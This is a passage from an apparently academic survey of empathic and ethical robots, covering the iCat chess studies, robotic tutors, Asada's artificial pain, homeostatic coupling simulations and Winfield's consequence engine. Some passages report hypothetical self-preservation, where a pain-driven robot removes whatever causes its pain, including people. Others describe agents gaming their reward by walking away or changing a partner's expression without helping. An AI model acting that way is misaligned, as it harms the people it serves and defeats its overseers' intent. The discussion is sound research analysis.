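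The second study, published in 2014, tested the empathic version of iCat at a Portuguese school. Sixteen children aged eight or nine, all of whom had taken chess lessons since first grade, played one exercise a week against it for five weeks. Each game lasted about 20 minutes. The child started with an advantage in weeks one, three and five, and iCat did in weeks two and four. The children filled in questionnaires after the first and last games.

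This time the ratings of social presence stayed roughly level, including the three aspects that had declined in the earlier study. Children's sense that their behaviour affected the robot's increased. Engagement, helpfulness and self-validation (how far iCat encouraged the children and made them feel capable) also held steady. The study mostly showed that these qualities did not fall, although Lim and Yalçin cite it as showing that empathic behaviour improved them.

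The comparison between the two studies is not controlled. The researchers kept the designs as similar as they could, but different children played in each, and the new iCat recalled past games as well as empathising. The recall alone might have kept children interested. A team including Neerincx and Hindriks later tested a robot that used memories of earlier sessions to adapt to each child. They report that, over five sessions in two months, this strategy kept 46 children aged eight to ten interested for longer and made them feel closer to the robot.

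The evidence that ratings stayed the same is also weak. The researchers compared average ratings in the first and last weeks, and took overlapping 95% confidence intervals as strong evidence of equivalent answers. With sixteen children, the intervals are wide. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, for example, each interval would extend about 0.37 points either side of the average, so the intervals would still overlap if the average fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The COMPASS researchers avoided this problem by setting a limit in advance.

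At the end, the children also rated how supported they felt by iCat. Their ratings were higher than those that 416 American children had given their peers on the original questionnaire. The comparison is weak, because the American children were about thirteen on average and were rating real friends and classmates, who sometimes behave badly. The children's answers were also inconsistent across the statements in the adapted questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally lies between 0 and 1, was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for the original. The researchers call 0.52 acceptable, but the usual minimum is about 0.7.

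Two experimenters were in the room during the games, and the researchers warn that children tend to say what they think adults want to hear. Interviews made the answers easier to interpret. All sixteen children said they understood iCat's expressions, but two couldn't explain how or got it wrong, for example saying the robot was happy when they played badly.

Children ranked esteem support highest of the four kinds of support, followed by emotional support, information and tangible assistance. iCat's deliberately bad moves failed partly because children didn't recognise them as help. One said, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" Seven children named the line "Lucky in love, unlucky in chess" as the strangest thing iCat said or did. iCat had only two jokes, so the children probably heard this one more than once over the five weeks.

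The ranking points to a problem with judging empathic robots by users' ratings. Praise is easy to notice and pleasant to hear, whereas a deliberate mistake works best if the child doesn't notice it. A designer who followed the ratings would drop the deliberate mistakes, the only behaviour in which the robot gave up an advantage to help the child. The children may have had a good reason for their ranking, though, because a victory means less if the opponent let them win.

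Seven children hoped that iCat could help with homework, four wanted its advice, and one would have invited it to sleep over. The researchers asked whether children believed that the robot's support was sincere and whether someone should tell them in advance that its concern wasn't real. These questions resemble the objection to companion robots for older people.

### When the robot's empathy is wrong or one-sided

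The group's other experiments compared versions of iCat directly. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) found that, after a single session, children had a better impression of the empathic robot than of the same robot without empathy. They also warned that badly chosen empathic behaviours could have the opposite effect, and that the right degree of empathy seemed to depend on the task and the child's preferences.

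In a study published in 2013, the robot iCat watched two people play chess against each other and commented on the game. It behaved empathically towards one player and neutrally towards the other. The player it treated empathically found it friendlier. The comparison was well controlled because both players shared the same robot and game, but the robot was also taking sides. The favoured player may have liked having a supporter, and the other may have felt slighted, whether or not iCat understood anyone's feelings.

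In *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues (2010) showed 133 people a four-minute video of an actor playing a cooperative game with the robot iCat. Each person saw one of six versions, in which the situation was either good or bad for the actor and the robot's response matched the situation, clashed with it or was neutral.

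People trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the actor's feelings, and perceived a closer relationship with it when the response was accurate. But when things were going badly, they rated the robot as more empathic if it responded as if they were going well. They may have taken its cheerfulness for encouragement, which Bee and colleagues would call reactive empathy. A high empathy rating therefore doesn't guarantee trust.

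The participants judged a robot's reactions to somebody else in a short video, so the result may not carry over to a child who knows the robot well. If it does, errors matter more in a long relationship. A child who played five games of 30 moves each with a robot that read feelings correctly 90% of the time would see 150 reactions, about 15 of them wrong. The voice software in Alfred, the virtual butler, was far less accurate than that when children spoke naturally.

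### The EMOTE tutors

Children can like a robot and feel supported by it without learning anything from it. In an early study by Martin Saerbeck and colleagues, published in 2010, however, children who were taught a language by a more supportive version of iCat were more motivated and scored higher on a test, although the lesson content was the same. The study lasted a single session, so novelty could have contributed.

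The European project EMOTE aimed to build robotic tutors that respond to pupils' feelings. It partly justified this with two meta-analyses of human teachers, which had found that pupils tend to do better when their teachers are empathic or have good relationships with them. The association doesn't prove that empathy causes the improvement, and a robot's empathy might work differently from a teacher's.

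Obaid, Aylett and colleagues (2018), in *Endowing a Robotic Tutor with Empathic Qualities*, tested a robot that taught map-reading on a large touchscreen table. Of 26 children aged ten or eleven, some had an empathic tutor and the others had the same tutor without the empathic behaviour. Children rated the empathic version as more empathic, but the researchers found no other significant difference, including in learning or in the children's relationship with the robot. If the groups were equal, with thirteen children each, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

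The project's other tutor worked with two pupils at once on a game about sustainable development. *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues, 2019) says it was designed to detect each pupil's feelings and the "emotional climate" between them. To develop its behaviour, the researchers used a variant of the Wizard of Oz method in which the hidden operator sees only what the robot's sensors can pick up, so the operator can't teach the robot to respond to things it cannot detect. In the studies themselves, the robot acted on its own.

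The researchers first compared pupils who learned with the empathic robot, a robot without empathy, or no robot. The empathic robot fostered meaningful discussion about sustainability. They count this as learning because pupils need to argue about the trade-offs the subject involves, but the discussion is not evidence that pupils knew more afterwards.

In the second study, groups of pupils used the robot in their classroom for two months. They made no significant learning gains, but their choices in the game became more sustainable, which could mean that they had learned something about sustainability or had become better at the game.

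The positive result came from a short study and the disappointing one from a long study, as the novelty effect would predict. But the two studies measured different things, so other explanations are possible. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues also cite a review that found learning gains from classroom robots only when teachers used them skilfully.

Empathy may also be less important to pupils than competence. In a 2018 long-term study of children and a robot tutor, Sofia Serholt traced breakdowns to the robot's failure to notice misunderstandings, its confusing help, and its inconsistency and unfairness. A sympathetic remark from a tutor that has misunderstood the question is unlikely to help. Paul Baxter and colleagues found in 2017 that adapting a robot's behaviour, language and level of performance to the child improved learning over two weeks, but only on a topic that was new to the children.

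### Long-term studies from 2025 and 2026

The iCat researchers relied on social presence as a sign that a robot could remain a companion. In *Robots as social companions*, Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked children repeatedly about social presence and companionship, and tested whether ratings of one predicted later ratings of the other. Perceived companionship predicted later social presence about half the time, but social presence generally didn't predict later companionship.

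Even the partial link may have come from differences between children. A child who likes robots in general will rate both highly each time, even if neither causes the other. Sharan and colleagues used a model that separates these stable differences from changes within each child, and found no consistent relationship over time. A robot that keeps its social presence for five weeks, as iCat appeared to, is therefore not necessarily becoming more of a companion.

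A robot's usefulness may do more than its charm to keep families using it. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families had a robot at home for activities connected with school. The researchers counted the hours in which someone actively used it, excluding reminders the robot gave on its own. Use generally fell as the novelty wore off, but the main activities held up better than extras such as jokes and dances. Many children found the main activities valuable and expected to keep using them. This fits children's reaction to the iCat's jokes. The published usage pattern comes from a single family, which the researchers considered fairly representative.

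Even steady use doesn't show that a child is better off. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of a commercial robot in the homes of autistic children, criticises researchers who treat engagement, enjoyment or ease of use as evidence of therapeutic value. It accepts that no treatment can work if the child ignores it, but notes that short studies can't detect dependency on the robot or changes in family life, and that a skill practised with a robot may not carry over to people.

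The study's solution is to remove the robot and see which benefits remain. The same test would suit iCat, whose praise was meant to make children feel capable at chess. Leite's group gave its last questionnaire after the fifth game and did not measure whether the children were more confident against human opponents.

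## Robots meant to develop empathy through experience, from 2012

iCat could learn which kind of support cheered up a particular child, but its designers had already chosen the kinds of support and written the sentences. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, thought that empathy specified in this way would be hard to extend beyond the situations the designers had in mind. He wanted robots to acquire it as children do, through their own bodies and the people who look after them.

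### Asada's criticism of designed empathy

Asada works in developmental robotics. Researchers in this field model how a human ability develops, run the model in a simulation or on a robot, and use the results to build better robots and to understand children.

Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012), in *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, criticised two pioneering emotional robots from Waseda University in Tokyo. WAMOEBA's emotional expressions depended on self-preservation and on parameters that stood for hormones. WE-4RII had a very expressive face and body. But the designers had specified almost everything the two machines did, which left the robots little room to learn to share a person's emotional state. Asada and colleagues proposed specifying as little as possible and letting the robot learn the rest by interacting with people.

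Asada and colleagues wanted robots to share people's distress directly, as well as infer it, and explained the difference with an example about doctors. A doctor can infer a patient's distress from medical knowledge and operate to relieve it, but often finds it hard to operate on their own child, whose distress they share. The researchers called the inference "empathy" and the direct sharing "sympathy", which correspond roughly to cognitive and affective empathy. The example is awkward for their aim, because the doctor who shares the patient's distress has trouble helping.

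### From emotional contagion to schadenfreude

Two years later, Asada (2014), in *Towards Artificial Empathy*, conceded that these definitions were imprecise and gave "sympathy" a different meaning. He proposed a sequence in which empathy develops as a child, or a robot, learns to tell itself apart from others:

| Stage | What the observer feels | What it must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | the other's emotion, automatically | nothing |
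| Emotional empathy | the other's emotion | its own state from the other's |
| Cognitive empathy | an emotion that fits what it understands of the other | its own view of a situation from the other's |
| Sympathy and compassion | a different emotion, such as concern for someone in pain | as above, while controlling its own emotion |
| Enjoyment of sad music | pleasure, although it perceives sadness | the self that listens from an imagined self that is sad |
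| Envy and schadenfreude | the opposite of the other's emotion | its own group from rival groups |

Asada illustrates contagion with a mouse that watches another mouse receive electric shocks while a tone sounds. The observing mouse later freezes when it hears the tone, although it has never been shocked. It does not need to understand what caused the fear to catch it.

Asada thinks synchronisation drives the sequence. A baby first synchronises with objects by hitting or shaking them, and then with a caregiver who adapts to the baby. Taking turns teaches the baby to hold back while the caregiver acts. Later the child can switch from one partner to another, or play with an imaginary one. Asada expects the same control to let a person register someone's distress without being overwhelmed by it.

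In the OCC model, pity and gloating differ only in whether the observer likes the other person. Asada places schadenfreude at the end of his developmental sequence, since feeling the opposite of what someone else feels takes more emotional control. A robot that completed the sequence would therefore be able to enjoy a rival's misfortune, but the sequence does not explain how the robot would learn to treat everyone as part of its own group.

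The order of the stages is also uncertain. Asada cites a study in which patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobe had trouble with cognitive empathy, and those with damage to another part had trouble with emotional empathy. He concludes that the two systems are separate but complementary, and that the cognitive one appears later. But it may not grow out of the emotional one, in which case a robot would need both from the start. Asada wrote that no computational model of the whole process existed, so researchers had built only parts of it.

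### Learning from a caregiver's imitation

Parents tend to copy their baby's facial expressions and exaggerate them, which psychologists call intuitive parenting. In *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) built a robot that used this habit to learn what facial expressions mean.

The robot had an internal emotional state, which changed with what happened to it and showed on its face. The caregiver imitated the face, so the robot saw a smile while it was itself in a pleased state. It then used Hebbian learning, in which a link becomes stronger whenever the two things it connects are active together. In its simplest form, the rule is

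Δ*w* = η × *s* × *f*,

where *s* is the activity of an internal state, *f* is the activity that a particular face produces, and η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and the caregiver smiles eight times while the robot is pleased and twice while it is displeased. With all activities equal to 1, the link from smiles to pleasure grows to 0.8 and the link from smiles to displeasure to 0.2. When the robot next sees a smile, pleasure wins. (These numbers are invented.)

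After learning, the robot could see a person's expression, enter the matching state and show it on its own face. The programmers of the virtual butler Alfred had needed recordings with emotion labels, but this robot used its own state as the label, so nobody had to tell it that a smile means pleasure. However, a robot whose caregiver laughed at its distress would learn to read laughter as distress.

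The designers took the space of possible emotions and the robot's own expressions from psychology, and the robot learned only how other people's faces correspond to them. Asada's later accounts of the work give no recognition rates. They place the robot between emotional contagion and emotional empathy, and nothing in them suggests that it responded to a caregiver's sadness other than by looking sad.

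In a model by Yukie Nagai, Asada and a colleague, a robot learned to distinguish its own movements from someone else's. Its vision was blurred at first, so it could not tell the two apart and linked both to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpened, it learned the difference but kept these links, so seeing a person move still activated the command for making that movement itself. The robot could then imitate people. This resembles the activity of mirror neurons, brain cells in monkeys that fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Asada acknowledges that the model concerns imitation, not empathy.

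### A recipe for empathy

In 2015 Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno published what they called a recipe for empathy and tested it on a robot named MEI. Unlike the previous two robots' emotions, MEI's states depended on the condition of its body. Its battery level or temperature determined whether it was in "distress" or "flourishing", terms Damasio uses to describe human feelings.

The approach used simplified versions of three brain systems: mirror neurons, the areas that sense the body, and the insula, which monitors the body's condition and seems to turn it into good or bad feelings. It also used motherese, the melodic speech that adults use with babies.

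People acted as caregivers, speaking to MEI in the comforting and approving tones that babies hear in their first months. MEI moved and vocalised in time with them while training statistical models that linked the dynamics of voice and movement to its physical state.

The researchers then tested it with voices it had not heard before. It associated happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and sad voices with distress 84% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time. A robot trained with the tones adults use to get a baby's attention could also recognise fear in adult voices.

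MEI could classify sad voices without having heard any in training, presumably because the comforting speech it had heard sounds similar. This is an efficient way to learn, but it means that MEI learned a resemblance between sounds. Deciding which of two states a voice expresses is much easier than finding out why somebody is sad.

Lim defended the approach by comparing it to building a castle. A theme park can build one with the right towers, but it would be more convincing if craftsmen built it with the original techniques. Similarly, an emotion might seem more authentic if it developed as human emotions do. Lim and Yalçin acknowledge that the robot was only a basic version. They point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery is low, and nobody thinks it feels bad. They leave open what more a robot would need to feel bad about its battery.

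### Artificial pain

Asada thought that the missing ingredient was pain. In 2018 Asada, in *Artificial Pain*, set out a hypothesis with six steps, of which researchers had taken only the first few, and those in part:

| Step | What existed |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot has a nervous system for pain | a touch sensor that can tell rubbing from hammering |
| 2. It comes to feel pain in others through a mirror system | models that link observed movements and faces to the robot's own, but not pain |
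| 3. Contagion, empathy and sympathy develop | pieces of the earliest stages, such as the robot that learned from imitation |
| 4. A first form of morality emerges | nothing |
| 5. The robot becomes a moral agent and also deserves moral treatment | nothing |
| 6. Society considers a legal system for robots and AI | questions for lawyers |

The sensor is a soft cylinder of silicone rubber containing a disc with iron particles in it. Four flat coils sit below the disc. When something presses on the rubber, the disc moves and changes the coils' electrical properties, and the sensor uses these changes to measure the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a much sharper signal than a rubbing finger.

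According to Asada's summary of the neuroscience, pain pathways carry information about where an injury is and how strong it is, but they also produce an unpleasant feeling and an urge to do something about it. The sensor can supply only the location and strength, so detecting a hammer blow isn't the same as being in pain. Asada planned to connect the sensor to a second pathway for gentle touch that can damp the pain signal, as rubbing a bruise does in people.

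The ideal robot would remember its own painful experiences, recall them when it saw someone in a similar situation, and act to reduce that person's pain. Asada says that robots still lack a link between sensing an injury and being motivated by it, the ability to recall past pain on seeing another's, and behaviour that helps. He calls the generation of moral behaviour "the story of fantasy". *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* (Asada, 2019) developed the idea further, with architectures for a robot's own pain and for pain it shares with others, but still presented it as a working hypothesis.

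### Machines with a body to keep in balance

Another group started from homeostasis, a wider idea than pain. Homeostasis keeps the body's internal state within the limits it needs to live, and Damasio, whose patients had influenced Picard, holds that feelings arise from it. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building machines, partly from soft materials, that would have to look after vulnerable bodies of their own and might therefore develop something like feelings. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to safety, arguing that a machine that understands people's feelings without being affected by them could behave like a sociopath, and that artificial empathy needs this kind of vulnerability.

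A machine that regulates only its own body has no reason to care about anyone else's. Kismet's drives also concerned only its own state. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) used simulations to examine what it would take to connect a machine's regulation of its own body to the state of another's.

Their agents learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward depended on a quantity called drive, *D*, which measures how far the agent's energy is from its ideal level:

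*r* = β × (*D*_before − *D*_after),

where β only sets the scale. An agent is rewarded whenever it gets closer to its ideal state. To couple two agents, Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

*D* = *D*_own + *w* × *D*_partner, with *w* = 0.5.

The simplest simulation was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and the other can't reach it. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it on. The published settings give a drive of about 0.05 for a well-fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. If the agent with food is well fed and its partner is hungry, the expected drives after one step are:

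| Action | Own drive | Partner's drive | *D* without coupling | *D* with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass the food | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Lower drive is better, so an uncoupled agent eats the food and a coupled agent shares it. If both agents are hungry, the coupled agent feeds itself first because its own drive counts twice as much as the other's.

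Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent, with twenty training runs for each:

| Agent | Can it observe the partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive affect its reward? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | it rarely shared |
| Cognitive | yes | no | it rarely shared |
| Affective | no | yes | it shared often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full | yes | yes | it shared mainly when the partner was hungry |

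They found the same difference between coupled and uncoupled agents in two larger worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food.

Yoshida and Man show that in the food-sharing task, eating is always the best choice for an agent that cares only about itself, whatever it observes, so the cognitive agent was almost certain to fail. The field is a more interesting test because a living partner might later rescue the agent. This gives even a selfish agent some reason to help, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to do so.

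The success of the coupled agents is less surprising, because the designers put the partner's welfare into the reward and chose its weight. The term *w* × *D*_partner plays the same role as *w* × W(*a*) in the opening section's formula for motivation, with the sign reversed because drive measures need. The agents have motivation in that sense, and they learned to act on it by helping. The experiment does not answer Asada's question of how a machine could come to care by itself.

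### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The first agents could directly observe each other's energy levels, but a robot can't do this with a person. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this direct access with "expressions". A fixed network turned each agent's energy level into five numbers that the other could observe. The agent with the food learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression.

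The table shows the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the corridor. Where there are two figures, the researchers tried two ways of feeding the expression to the agent.

| Agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 and 356 | 295 and 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its ideal energy and never receives food would reach the lower limit after about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents' partners apparently starved after getting little help. Agents with an untrained, random decoder did surprisingly well, and Yoshida and Man can't fully explain why.

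Decoding worked because both agents had identical networks for producing expressions, which is like assuming that another person's face works exactly like one's own. The researchers defend this assumption for animals of the same species. A robot and a person don't share such a network, so the robot would need something like the caregiver's imitation to link its low battery to the person's grief.

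Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the idea in a small hand-written program without learning, so that every step could be inspected. The agent plans ahead and scores only its own predicted internal state. The partner's distress affects this score because it feeds into the agent's own distress, with a weight λ. In a one-step version of the food task, the agent switched from eating to sharing when λ passed about 0.91. Showing the agent its partner's state without this coupling had no effect, and the helping disappeared when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed the agent a false signal about the partner.

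Sanyal argues that this is more than a disguised reward for helping, because the score has no term for the partner's welfare. But the difference seems to be mainly in where the partner's distress enters the calculation. The distress still lowers the score indirectly, which changes how the agent ranks its actions.

The most useful result is that the agent never helped in the corridor when food gave less energy and moving used more, however strong the coupling. Even when another's distress affects an agent's own internal state, that doesn't guarantee the agent will help.

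### When sharing distress leads to avoidance

In all of these simulations, a partner's drive affected a coupled agent at any distance, so the agent could relieve the distress only by bringing food. People can also avoid someone else's distress, for example by crossing the street or changing the channel.

In Yoshida and Man's corridor, drive is the square of the energy level, and half of the partner's drive is added to the agent's own. A partner with an energy of −0.8 has a drive of 0.64, so it adds 0.32. One portion of food raises the partner's energy to −0.7 and lowers the added amount to 0.245, a reduction of 0.075. If this coupling worked only while the partner was in sight, walking out of sight would remove all 0.32 at once. An agent that follows its reward would then leave, and the more it shared the partner's distress, the more it would gain by leaving.

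The 2025 version raises a related problem. Its agent responds to an estimate based on the partner's expression, so changing that expression without feeding the partner would reduce the agent's drive just as well. The agents had no way to do this, so the experiments could not test for it.

A robot that shares another's distress might relieve its own without helping, and Asada's sequence only partly addresses this problem. Sympathy in his later sense requires the observer to stop matching the other's emotion and feel something different, roughly as a good surgeon does. A robot would also have to keep track of how the other is doing when it can't see them, and value the other's actual improvement over its own relief. None of the robots or simulations had both abilities. A simple experiment would be to let an agent whose internal state is coupled to another's choose between getting food for the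 other and leaving through a door.

### Robots that suffer or protect themselves

Lim, who had built a robot with a rudimentary form of distress, later questioned with Yalçin whether anyone should build robots that really feel. Their first concern is that creating a robot capable of pain could amount to inflicting pain on it, which more sincere sympathy for people may not justify. Their second is that a robot driven to reduce its own pain would have a kind of survival instinct, and might try to remove whatever causes the pain, possibly including the people who come to it for empathy.

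The first concern applies only if the robot feels something. Asada accepts the implication, since he hypothesizes that a robot that behaves morally may also have a right to moral treatment. Sanyal does not claim that the simulated agent is conscious or has moral status, and its "distress" is a number that measures a shortage of energy.

The second concern applies whether or not an agent has feelings. Any agent rewarded for keeping its own energy in balance has a reason to protect its energy supply. Yoshida and Man's coupled agent already eats first when both agents are hungry, though it can do little harm in their simulations because it can only move, eat and share. A designer could raise *w* above 1 to put the partner first, but the helper would be worse off. In Sanyal's corridor, the helper's energy losses rose sharply at the strongest coupling.

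## Robots that simulate consequences before acting, from 2014

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed a hungry partner because its hunger raised an internal quantity they had learned to keep low. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, did not use such an internal state. He thought a robot could protect people by predicting how each of its possible actions would affect them and itself.

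### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", a simulator inside the robot that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. Earlier robots had simulated themselves. One four-legged robot did so to learn the shape of its body, and to relearn it after damage, but its model left out its surroundings.

The consequence engine repeats the same cycle twice a second:

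1. A tracking system reports where the robot and the others are and how they are moving.
2. The simulator runs one possible next action a few seconds into the future, together with the expected movements of everyone else.
3. An evaluator scores how dangerous the result is for the robot and for each of the others.
4. After doing this for every possible action, the engine applies a rule to the scores and passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks the one that best serves its task.

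The controller also works without the engine. Winfield wrote in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) that the engine only rules out actions. If the engine blocks three actions out of ten, the controller still chooses freely among the other seven.

Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, argued that such a filter can't make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly blocks a safe action, the robot is only more cautious than necessary. If it wrongly allows an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done without the filter. But both errors can occur together, since the engine could block the safe action that the controller preferred and allow an unsafe second choice.

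### One decision step by step

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result | Does the engine allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
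| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls in | no |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in | no |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot collides with the person | yes |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls in | no |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it allows only the action or actions least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ and the lowest, 4, is for moving ahead right, so the robot does that and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If the rule had counted only the robot's safety, the robot would have turned left or stood still.

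Winfield and colleagues compare this with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

The rule also treats actions as "equally safe" when the person is doomed whatever the robot does. If every action scored 10 for the person, the first branch would apply and the robot would protect itself. When the scores differ, the person has absolute priority. If one action destroys the robot (10) and leaves the person unharmed (0), and another leaves the robot unharmed (0) and gives the person a slight knock (1), the rule chooses the first.

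The rule also weakens Winfield's argument that the engine can't make a robot less safe. A robot that only avoids collisions would never bump into someone on purpose, but this one will if it predicts that they are about to fall into the hole. If they were only walking up to look at it, the engine has caused a collision that the ordinary controller would have avoided.

### Rescuing one robot from a hole

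Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The hole was an imaginary square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the engine and a goal on the far side of the hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it. H swerved to avoid anything close in front of it, so A could rescue H by getting in its way.

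The simulator ran on a laptop connected to A by Wi-Fi, at about 600 times real speed. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, which was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. The researchers therefore gave A 30 points it could move to, arranged in a grid around the hole and the goal.

The working program was less of a pure filter than the design. It gave each of the 30 points a score that was higher the closer the point was to A's goal and lower if A or H would be in danger. A then moved towards the point with the highest score. When the simulator predicted that H would fall in, an extra term favoured points near H. Winfield and colleagues say this term wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The designers had thus built in the assumption that going towards someone in danger is usually a good idea, rather than leaving A to derive it from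 the simulation alone.

When A was alone, it always drove around the hole. With H in the arena, A started towards its goal, turned aside as soon as the engine predicted that H would fall in, deflected H and then continued to the goal. It rescued H in every run. The engine modelled H as moving in a straight line, which was not quite accurate, but it made a new prediction every half second, so the errors shrank as A got closer.

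### Two robots in danger

Winfield wrote on his blog that the group felt the paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and headed for it. The table shows how many stand-ins A rescued in 33 runs.

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
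| Both | 3 | 9% |

A had time to save at least one of the two robots. The videos showed that in the failed runs it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield called this dithering. The engine did not record its previous choice, so every half second it compared two nearly equal dangers again, and a tiny change in position could reverse the result. Re-evaluating this often had corrected A's errors when only one robot was in danger, but with two it kept A from committing to either rescue.

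A's successes were partly due to luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger slightly earlier, and A set off before the engine predicted the other. In the three best runs, A finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the second robot too.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought that such a rule was a matter for ethicists. This is a good reason for not programming whose life matters more, but H and H2 were identical. A rule to pick one at random and stick with it would have favoured neither and would probably have saved one in most of the 14 failed runs. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had given his later fictional robots such a random element so that they wouldn't freeze.

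### An architecture based on the simulation theory of cognition

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, connected the engine to the theory that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive and act. When someone imagines opening a door, for example, the brain rehearses the movement and how it would feel without carrying it out. Some psychologists believe that people understand each other's emotions in the same way. Most earlier designs for ethical robots, including Arkin's governor, checked actions against rules written in logic instead of simulating them.

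Vanderelst and Winfield put the simulator into a separate "ethical layer" on top of the robot's normal controller. It has a model of the robot, a model of the human and a model of the world. The model of the human could in principle include emotions, but in the experiments it consisted of four assumptions:

- She walks in a straight line to her goal.
- She is less safe the closer she gets to the dangerous place.
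- She stops if the robot comes within half a metre.
- She prefers the robot to follow her orders.

The researchers used two Nao robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. One had the ethical layer, and the other stood in for the human. The arena contained two tables, A and B, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The ethical robot guessed which table the "human" was heading for from the direction of her gaze. It then considered moving to at most five places: the two tables and three points on her expected path where it could intercept her. The e-puck had considered 30. Vanderelst and Winfield justify the small number partly with evidence that people also weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

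The layer scored the safety of the human and of the robot with the same function,

*I* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. Someone who ends up at the dangerous table scores 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. If the human's score is 0.75 or less, which means she ends up within about 36 cm of the danger, only her safety counts. If it is higher, the layer considers the robot's own safety and whether it is following her order, with obedience counting for more.

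Four experiments tested whether these priorities matched Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot is heading for the dangerous table, and the human stands still and gives no order | went to the safe table |
| The human orders the robot to go to the dangerous table | obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | intercepted her, although this took it closer to the danger than she was |
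| The same, but she has ordered the robot to go to the other table | intercepted her first, then carried out the order |

All four experiments used the same program, and only the goals, the order and the position of the danger changed. They show that the priorities work as intended in a simple case. They are weaker evidence that the robot could protect a person, because the rescuer's top speed was more than twice that of the "human", who always stopped when the rescuer blocked her way. The second experiment also shows a drawback of obedience, since the robot walks into danger to follow an order that serves no purpose.

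The new layer overrode the robot's behaviour only when the best option was clearly better than the next, so that small differences wouldn't make the robot switch back and forth. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) presented a later demonstration by Vanderelst in which a Nao robot faced two "humans" in danger. The robot was still indecisive, but it saved both.

### The same machinery in a harmful robot

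*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) uses a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on where it is. The player has a robot assistant, Walter, which can see through the cups. The experiment replaced the cups with two buttons on the floor, which the Nao robots pressed by standing on them. The assistant had the correct answer, and the "human" guessed.

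The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. For each option, the program predicted where both would end up and scored the result with the same function as before, except that *d* was now the distance from the wrong button. This gave a score for the human, *q*_h, and one for the robot, *q*_e. One line of code combined them into the value *q* by which the robot ranked its options, and the researchers changed only that line:

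| Robot | Value of an option | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*_h | does nothing | points to the correct one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*_e | goes there itself and blocks her | goes to the correct one and leaves her to lose |
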